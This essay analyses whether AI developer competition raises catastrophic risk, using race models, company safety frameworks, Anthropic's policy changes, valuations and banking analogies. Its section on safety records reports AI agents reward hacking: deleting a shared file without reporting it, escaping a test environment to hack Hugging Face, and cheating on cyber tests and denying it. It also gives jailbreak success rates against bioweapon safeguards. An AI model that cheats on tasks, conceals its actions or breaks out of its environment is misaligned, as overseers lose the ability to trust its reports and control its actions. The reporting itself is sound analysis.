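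Domestic consolidation could still help if it left the leader further ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose two American developers have capabilities of 10 and 9.9 and the best Chinese developer has 9.3. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.1. If the two American developers merged and the combined company still had a capability of 10, the lead and the safety level would both rise to 0.7. Merging the second developer with the fifth, or the third with the fourth, would not change the safety level.

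The value of such a lead depends on how long it lasts and whether the leader chooses to use it for safety. Open-weight models, the best of which are nearly all Chinese, trail the frontier by roughly four to ten months. In Gan's contest model, a developer seven months ahead of a single rival has a 63 percent chance of winning the prize, a comfortable position that still leaves considerable incentive to race.

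### What the results depend on

The table compares the models by how a catastrophe starts and what an additional developer does.

| Model | How a catastrophe starts | From one developer to two | Beyond two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner took too few precautions | More dangerous | More dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own |
| Polborn | The least restrained developer crosses a hidden line | More dangerous | Safer, if newcomers are no more eager to win |
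| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The first to reach AGI spent too little on safety | More dangerous | More dangerous |
| Gan, shared danger | Labs move too fast on average | More dangerous | More dangerous until labs reach full speed |
| Gan, danger per lab | Each lab adds its own risk | More dangerous | More dangerous in total, though each lab may slow down |
| Choi and colleagues | A firm launches an unsafe product | Either | Not covered |
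| Tan | The first state to deploy gets it wrong | More dangerous | Not covered |

The most robust result about the number of developers is that adding a first rival raises risk, but it has limited use because no government can reduce the world to one developer by approving domestic mergers. Going from about ten developers to nine is a more realistic change, and models estimate that its effect would be anywhere from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. Which model is right depends on whether AI risks are shared or separate, and on who the tenth developer is.

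The models' results are more consistent on the value of a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger falls when skill matters more than the speed gained by skimping on safety. The danger rises with α in Polborn's model, with κ in Gan's, and with the advantage of launching first in Choi and colleagues'. In Tan's model, the rush weakens as the second state's share grows. In Gan's model with three labs, halving κ cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than removing one lab would. A head start matters less when customers can easily switch to a better AI model that comes out later, as many now do. It would matter much more if the leader's AI began to build the next model faster than anyone else could.

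## Do AI developers cut safety when rivals press them?

In most race models, a developer with a close rival takes less care than it would alone. This is hard to check against real companies, because they test their AI models in private and seldom explain their release dates. Their published safety policies are the easiest place to start, since several companies say there what they might do if a rival is careless.

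### What the safety frameworks allow

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It usually sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards for models that cross them. Thirteen organizations had published a framework by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London research group GovAI, found that at least six of these organizations take or might take rivals' models into account.

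| Company (date of framework) | How rivals' models affect the decision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. |
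| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | It may lower its security if publicly available models are about as capable and less well protected. |
| Meta (February 2025) | It treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe scenario would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon (February 2025) | It looks for help beyond what public research and existing tools offer. |

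These companies all judge marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with some baseline. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's poorly guarded model, a company's strict safeguards on its own model take time and money but prevent little. Williams and colleagues reply that companies in other industries rarely use competitors as the baseline. An aircraft maker could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

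The companies' argument works if the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, as in Polborn's model. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is generally true. A terrorist may not know which AI model has the weakest safeguards, or may gain more from using two together than from either alone. Bad health advice harms more people when more companies' AI models give it. Each AI model that might escape human control adds to the risk, as each lab does in one version of Gan's model.

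A company could also misjudge its rival's model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic would know much less about a model it had not built.

Small concessions also compound. If six developers each relax their safeguards once because they consider a 5 percent rise in total risk too small to matter, total risk rises by 34 percent.

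A single careless rival can trigger a clause like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so each new developer is another possible trigger. A merger between two careful developers would not remove any of these triggers. Open-weight models make this worse, because the best ones are Chinese and would keep raising the baseline even if all the American developers merged.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic had to consult governments first. In October 2024 it replaced this with the broader exception in the table.

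Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic would apply strict safeguards unless a rival's conduct excused it. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect that day separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

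Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The small-town banks that Carlson and colleagues studied also changed their behaviour when a rival became more likely, before one arrived.

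In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The think tank RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive put more weight on competition, telling TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

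Competition was therefore one reason among several. Anthropic might have had to rewrite the policy even without rivals, because the old one required safeguards it may not have been able to build.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving AI that could greatly speed up research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable AI can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard, Anthropic will try hard to match it at a similar cost, but won't necessarily delay.

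Anthropic made no commitment for the most dangerous case in race models, a close rival that is careless. In April it added that it might pause in other situations too. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Both commitments to delay would apply more often if there were fewer developers. A clear lead is easier to establish over two rivals than over nine. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are careful enough is 81 percent with two rivals and 39 percent with nine.

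Anthropic also added a rule that if an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report behind it. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic revised it four times between April and July.

### Release dates

Release dates show what companies do, not just what their policies commit them to, but outsiders rarely know how long a company had planned to test a model. Artificial Analysis counted four frontier launches in eight days in July 2026. The companies could have been responding to each other, or they could have installed the same generation of chips at about the same time.

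The reports of rushed testing cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* are also ambiguous. A developer might shorten its tests because it wants to beat a rival, because AI now runs them faster, or because a new model differs little from one it has already tested.

Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). CEO Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was too slow by January. Frontier developers' leads are now so short that a six-week delay could use up half of one.

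The delay shows that a developer with a close rival can slow down, but not that the rivalry has no effect. Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else at the time, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a lead allows a developer to be careful. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait, since a model that helped hackers could bring lawsuits. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. A company can hold back a product while using it to build the next one, and in Gan's model the danger comes from building the next one.

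AI developers face strong financial pressure to go faster. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that developers will have to outpace competitors to earn a return on that spending. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told her that staff at the companies keep asking one another whether they should stop.

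Specialists expect competitive pressure to cause harm. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated competitive dynamics at 3.49 on a five-point severity scale, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest of 24 risks. On average, they saw a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the estimate includes events far milder than mass death.

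The experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic precautions, in which they still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The five included the centralization of power but not competitive dynamics. If the experts are right, merging developers to reduce competition could replace a risk that such precautions can reduce with one that is harder to control.

### A race game for people and language models

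Experiments can vary competition directly, though only in a simplified setting. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play an AI race game. They compared the results with those of 341 people who had played the two-player version in an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han.

Each player runs a company and chooses between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves the company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival is safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival is unsafe. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending. When it ends, the company in front wins 100 points, or the two share them if they are tied.

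A winner also risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback rises in proportion to the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk of a setback is 60 percent. If both companies are always safe, each ends with 59 points. If one is unsafe once, it wins the whole prize. Its risk of a setback is under 7 percent, so it can expect about 103 points, while its rival gets 8.6. A company facing a careful rival therefore does best by being slightly less careful.

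People chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. Among the models, the share ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5.

The best predictor of a person's choice was the rival's previous move, and people were more likely to act unsafely after a rival had done so. People who had fallen behind also took more risk. Domingos and Han measured people's general appetite for risk before the game, but it barely predicted their choices. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference either.

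Only language models played the larger races, and adding players had no steady effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Adding players also lowers the points each player gets when everyone is safe, from 1 a round with two players to 0 with four and -0.2 with five. Even a clear rise in unsafe choices could therefore have come from safe development no longer earning points, rather than from rivalry itself.

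The results from the models are weak evidence about companies. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as risk-loving instead of cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Changing the number of players had a much smaller effect. One small model recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The results from people are more useful, but in the game a setback hurts only the winner, so harm to outsiders is left out.

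### Different records under the same pressure

A public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 shows large differences in safety between companies selling to the same customers, which suggests that competition alone does not decide how careful developers are. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

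Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
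| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders in sales and capability, took the best seven places. This counts against the view that pressure always makes developers careless. But customers notice when an agent cheats, so competition gives companies a reason to prevent it. The two leaders also have more revenue to spend on the problem. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so scores depend heavily on the model as well as the developer.

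A good score in December does not rule out later incidents. In July, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks cheated and that most would not admit it (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

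Reward hacking may still be relevant to catastrophic risk. InternetUA cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against weapons misuse bear more directly on the worst outcomes. A single attempt to get help with a biological weapon broke through the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 percent of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be 77 percent against Astra and 96 percent against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can block a suspicious user. But a persistent attacker would gain proportionally less from Neon's weaker safeguards than the single-attempt rates suggest.

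### Can developers compete on safety?

Amodei argues that rivalry can also make companies safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Companies can adopt safety techniques that a rival publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

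Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom on safety. His strategy works better when Anthropic leads, but Anthropic speeds up the field by leading.

Williams and colleagues see other commercial rewards for safety, including customer trust and more influence over future rules. They add that a company that recognizes a risk and then weakens its safeguards because a rival did may find it harder to defend itself in court.

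Safety frameworks are the best evidence for Amodei's claim. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies added filters against bioweapons. But this is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and the other companies might have acted anyway.

Exceptions to these precautions also spread. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks that took other models into account, and OpenAI did so in April. If companies copied Anthropic's precautions, they may also have copied its exceptions.

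Customers and recruits can reward developers only for safety they can see. Trackers like Gray Swan's make it easier to compare how often AI agents cheat, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's security would stop a foreign intelligence service.

The leaders' example also has less effect on companies that win customers mainly through low prices. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test. If a catastrophe can start at the least careful developer, competition on safety must include companies like these to prevent it.

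## Does an AI developer have enough to lose to be careful?

Companies that win customers with low prices earn little from each one, so on the charter value theory they have little to protect. The leading developers have far more to lose. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026 (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The offering raised about $91.6 billion, and Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). One of them was Google, a rival that would share the loss if Anthropic failed.

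Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), then fell within minutes from over $111 to around $97 (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026). If $83 a share values the company at $1.5 trillion, that drop left its owners with about $250 billion less to lose, though the danger from its models had not changed. Terrats, in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), described the period after the listing as "two whiplash weeks" and a poor basis for judging the offering.

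### How much of the value is steady profit?

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it came from revaluing notes that convert into Anthropic shares, which had risen in value, and that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

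In the third quarter, revenue was $16.8 billion and the adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, which gives a profit of about $1.85 billion, or $7.4 billion a year. If that profit continued forever without growing, it would be worth about $250 billion at the 3 percent annual discount rate that Gan uses, and $74 billion at 10 percent. Today's profit therefore accounts for between 5 and 16 percent of the $1.5 trillion.

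The rest depends on growth. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a valuation specialist at New York University, estimated Anthropic's fair value at $1.48 trillion, assuming that its revenue will approach $1 trillion by 2036, about 15 times its current rate. His revenue forecasts for that year ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, according to the Chinese news report *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (金融界, 2026). In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) doubts that anyone can make such forecasts, since nobody knows what the industry will look like in five years.

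Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic depends on how large the AI market becomes and on Anthropic's share of it. If the market grows, several developers can prosper together, and each has a growing business to protect, like a bank with a valuable charter. A larger market share has to come from rivals, so it is more like a prize that developers compete for. Anthropic's plans put considerable weight on winning that prize. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is AI that helps build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop it.

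### Why a bigger stake may not help

Gan separates a lab's enterprise value, which it has if it survives the race, from the prize, which only the winner gets. When labs are level, the prize share, π, is also the fraction of each lab's expected value that depends on winning.

Gan varied the prize share for three labs and held the advantage of a head start, κ, fixed. As before, the hurdle is how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it.

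| Prize share | Prize compared with one lab's enterprise value | Hurdle, per month | Computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Equal | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 3 times | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 9 times | 12.0% | 95% | 81% |

In this model, how fast the labs race depends on how the value is split, not on the total. If the prize and the enterprise values all became ten times larger, the labs would race exactly as fast as before, because a catastrophe would cost each lab ten times more but a better chance of winning would also be worth ten times more. In the no-gambling condition for banks, by contrast, a more valuable charter makes a bank more careful, because the gain from a gamble doesn't grow with the charter.

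Market power can therefore make an AI developer more careful or less careful. Suppose Gan's three labs start with a prize share of 50 percent, and weaker competition then doubles what every surviving lab earns, whoever wins. The prize share falls to 33 percent and the hurdle to about 5.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to between 53 and 75 percent. If market power instead doubles the prize, because the winner can shut the others out, the prize share rises to 67 percent. The labs then race at full speed, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. A merger that left two companies could slow their race if it made both businesses secure, or speed it up if it gave each a shot at monopoly.

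Late-2026 valuations seem closer to the bottom of the table than the top, though the evidence is crude. If Anthropic's revenue after losing the race matched Damodaran's worst case, about four-fifths of its expected revenue would depend on winning. But his worst case also allows for a disappointing market in which no company does well, so the true fraction is probably lower. We also can't settle the question from how fast the companies are moving, because in Gan's model a prize share of 25 percent with a head start that counts for twice as much produces the same race as the baseline.

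By this reasoning, companies with older businesses should feel less pressure to race, because their other profits don't depend on winning. Tangermann noted that SpaceX already had a successful rocket business when it listed in June at $1.75 trillion. Yet its Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs. The rocket business would survive an AI scandal, so it may protect SpaceX from the consequences of carelessness as much as it gives the company something to lose.

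A company whose value is falling may be a greater worry. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than the last one). If he is right, OpenAI has less to protect and more reason to take risks to win, like the failing banks that reacted most strongly to competition.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

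A prudent bank usually survives a reckless rival's failure and may gain its customers. But Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt Anthropic, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). A catastrophe would destroy careful developers as well as careless ones.

That makes caution less valuable. The bank in the earlier example earned $1 a period, had a charter worth $10 and refused a gamble that would gain it 50 cents, because a 10 percent chance of ruin cost it 90 cents in expected charter value. If rivals also have a 10 percent chance each period of destroying everyone, whatever the bank does, then even a careful bank can expect fewer years of profit, and its charter is worth only $5.26. The gamble now costs it 43 cents, less than the 50 cents it would gain,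 so the bank accepts. In the same way, a reckless AI developer reduces the future profits other developers can expect, which weakens their reason to be careful.

Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the harm it might do. Suppose an AI disaster killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each, a total of $10 trillion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's count, and raised about $118 billion in November. Together, these sums would cover about 2.5 percent of the damages.

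The company's owners would lose the whole company, but no more than the $1.5 trillion it is worth at the offer price. A precaution that cut the chance of this disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would save outsiders $10 billion on average and the owners only $1.5 billion. If the precaution cost $5 billion, a company that cared only about its owners would skip it.

A larger company has slightly more reason to take precautions. If two such companies merged, the new company would have $3 trillion to lose and would pay up to $3 billion for the same precaution. This does not contradict Gan, because the precaution costs the same whatever the company's size, while a larger company loses more from a delay.

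The people who run these companies would die in the worst disasters like everyone else, so money is not their only reason for care. That danger has not stopped them from developing AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Another difference is that a bank chooses its risks year after year, and caution this year protects its charter for the next, whereas caution in an AI race can make a company fall behind. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion if it keeps up and $300 billion if it falls behind. Hurrying makes it 10 percentage points less likely to fall behind but adds 2 points to the chance of catastrophe. The expected gain is $120 billion and the expected loss is at most $30 billion, so it hurries. If a company that fell behind were still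 worth $1.3 trillion, the expected gain would be only $20 billion, less than the expected loss, and the company would do better to wait.

So far the AI race has looked more like banking than this example suggests. Leads have lasted months, and companies that fell behind have caught up. But if AI starts to speed up its own development enough, the company in front could stay there permanently.

### Lawsuits, customers and directors

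Smaller failures do threaten a developer's value. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. The settlement equaled about four-fifths of Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit. Anthropic has also promised some customers to cover certain losses without a cap, and it warned investors that it could lose customers' trust after a severe incident.

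These pressures help prevent a catastrophe when the same flaw causes small accidents first. A company that loses customers because its agents break out of test environments has a commercial reason to fix the problem before a more capable agent does something worse. But weak safeguards against biological weapons may cause no trouble until someone succeeds in using one.

Anthropic has shown that a company with a lot to lose can slow down. Eleven days after Anthropic listed, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI.

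Anthropic's legal form also gives its directors more freedom than most to consider losses that fall on outsiders, which the charter value theory leaves out. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz is more skeptical, noting that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust and that the company does not intend to pace development alone.

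### Making developers insure

A government could make developers bear more of the harm they might cause by requiring them to insure against it. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Without insurance, halving the risk saves its owners $500 million a year on average, because they can lose at most $100 billion. With full insurance at a premium equal to the expected harm, halving the risk cuts the annual premium from $10 billion to $5 billion, which saves the owners ten times as much.

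This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. If it charges every developer the same premium, it repeats the mistake of flat-rate deposit insurance, and an insured developer has even less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares how much insurance discourages care with how much insurers can encourage it by inspecting companies, setting conditions, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. Critics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking, so competition among insurers can also cause problems.

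The article, whose author works for an AI underwriting company, proposes a narrow insurance mandate that covers catastrophes, not routine accidents. It favours a single specialized insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the companies it covers. The proposal would forbid a developer from using an insurer of which it is the sole owner, because the developer would still bear the loss. A mutual could also give developers a reason to watch one another, because each would help pay for a rival's disaster. But a mutual with only three or four members would have few companies to share a large claim.

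Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as Zeballos-Roig reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). No insurer could pay a claim after human extinction. An insurance mandate would therefore work best for disasters that are too large for a developer to pay for but small enough for insurers to survive.

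Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the risk could be reduced. If each of the three labs counted all the danger its research creates for the industry, as a perfectly priced policy might make it do, each would cut the share of its computing power used for capability from 50 to 3.1 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the race for the prize instead would lower it to 12 percent. With Gan's lower starting risk of 25 percent, charging labs for the danger they create for the industry slows them more than removing the race does. Neither calculation includes harm to the public, so a policy that also charged for that would slow labs further.

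## Does the prospect of rescue make large firms reckless?

Even an insurer that misjudges a developer's risk collects a premium, but a government rarely charges in advance for a rescue that everyone expects. A company can therefore be protected for years without paying. Large banks have been in this position for decades, and economists have tried to measure what the protection is worth and how it changes banks' behavior.

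### Eleven banks

In May 1984, depositors ran on Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, which had lost heavily on loans to oil and gas companies. Deposit insurance covered only about a tenth of its deposits. Many smaller banks kept money there, and officials feared that its failure would bring them down too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, promised to repay every depositor and general creditor in full, insured or not. It took over most of the bank's shares and replaced its managers, and the old shareholders lost almost everything.

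That September the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told Congress that regulators would not let the eleven largest banks fail. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, compared how bank shares then performed with how they would be expected to perform given the rest of the market. Shares in the banks that investors thought too big to fail gained value, and shares in the others lost value.

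Although Continental's rescue had ruined its own shareholders, shareholders of other banks gained when more rescues were promised, because the promise covered the people who lend to banks.

### Cheap loans for risky banks

Suppose a bank has $10 from its owners and borrows $90 from uninsured lenders, who accept any deal that repays them $91.80 on average, a 2 percent return. The bank can make safe loans that will be worth $104 next year, or risky loans that have a 90 percent chance of being worth $110 and a 10 percent chance of being worth $30. The risky loans are worth $102 on average, $2 less than the safe ones. The lenders can see which loans the bank makes.

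| Chance of rescue, as lenders see it | Interest the lenders want on the risky plan | Owners' average from the risky plan | Owners' average from the safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | $10.20 | $12.20 |
| 50% | 5.6% | $13.45 | $12.20 |
| Certain | 2.0% | $16.38 | $12.20 |

Without a chance of rescue, lenders charge for the risk, so the owners prefer the safe loans. A rescue chance of about 30 percent is enough to make them prefer the risky ones. If rescue is certain, it costs the government $6.18 on average. The owners gain $4.18, and the other $2 is lost because the risky loans return less on average.

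The owners in this example lose their whole $10 whenever the risky loans fail, with or without a rescue. Wiping out shareholders, as the FDIC did at Continental, therefore doesn't remove the incentive to take the risk. Making the lenders bear losses too would help.

On the other side, cheap borrowing adds to the bank's charter value, which gives it something more to protect.

### Do protected banks take more risk?

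The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that the expectation of rescue was worth up to $70 billion a year to large American banks in 2011 and 2012, and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. Such estimates vary widely, because big banks might borrow cheaply for other reasons, such as having bonds that are easier to sell.

It is harder to show that banks use the advantage to take risks. Afonso, Santos and Traina (2014), in *Do "Too-Big-To-Fail" Banks Take On More Risk?*, used the ratings agency Fitch's scores for how likely governments were to support 224 banks in 45 countries. When a bank's score rose by one notch, the share of its loans that were in trouble later rose by about 8 percent of the usual level. But governments may promise support to banks already heading for trouble, which would produce the same pattern.

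Dam and Koetter's *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012) estimates how the expectation of rescue affected risk-taking by German banks. It uses local politics, which influenced which banks were rescued but did not otherwise affect how risky they were. A rise of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue raised a bank's probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-Out Policies*, found that in a large sample of banks from rich countries, protected banks took no more risk than others unless the state owned them, but their unprotected competitors took much more. A bank that borrows cheaply can undercut its rivals, and thinner margins leave those rivals with less to lose if they fail. If AI works the same way, a guarantee of rescue for one developer could do most of its harm by leading its competitors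 to take more risk, because they would have to keep up without the cheap loans.

### Too many to fail

Breaking up large banks might not end the expectation of rescue. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models a regulator that must decide what to do with failed banks. When only a few fail, healthy banks can buy them. When most fail together, nobody with banking experience has the money to buy them all, and the regulator finds it cheaper to rescue some of them.

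A bank's owners lose it if it fails alone, but it may be rescued if the other banks fail too. Because banks can foresee this, each has a reason to make the same loans as its neighbours. The incentive is stronger for small banks. A large bank that survives a crisis can profit by buying failed small ones, which gives it a reason to lend differently from them, but a small bank could not afford to buy a large one.

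Savings and loan associations, American lenders that specialized in mortgages, were mostly small. More than a thousand failed between 1986 and 1995, and the cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

### From Lehman to Credit Suisse

In 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. The panic that followed was so severe that the government rescued the insurer AIG the next day, and Congress soon authorized $700 billion to support the financial system. Barth and Prabha point out that the biggest banks have since grown much bigger.

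The reforms that followed mainly aimed to plan a large bank's failure in advance, so that officials would not have to choose between a bailout and another Lehman. In a resolution plan, or "living will", a bank explains how officials could take it over and wind it up while payments and other essential services continue. Large banks must also issue debt that officials can convert into shares, a process known as bail-in.

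Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded with $10 from its owners, $15 of bonds that can be written down or converted into shares if the bank fails, and $75 of deposits. If its assets fall to $85, the owners lose their $10, and the bondholders lose $5 and receive shares in place of the other $10. The bank can reopen with its deposits intact and $10 of equity held by the former bondholders, and taxpayers pay nothing. Because bondholders know this could happen, they should charge risky banks more interest.

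The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, later evaluated the reforms and concluded that they had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk without material side effects, though gaps remained (FSB, 2021). It also took the movement in market indicators as a sign that investors believed in the reforms.

*Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, noted that global banks' funding advantage had shrunk since the reforms but was still comparable to its pre-crisis level. Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, argued that too big to fail was "still with us". He objected that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had treated equity mainly as a way to avoid bankruptcy and discourage risk. A bank with plenty of equity also has less need to sell assets quickly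 after a loss, which protects other banks.

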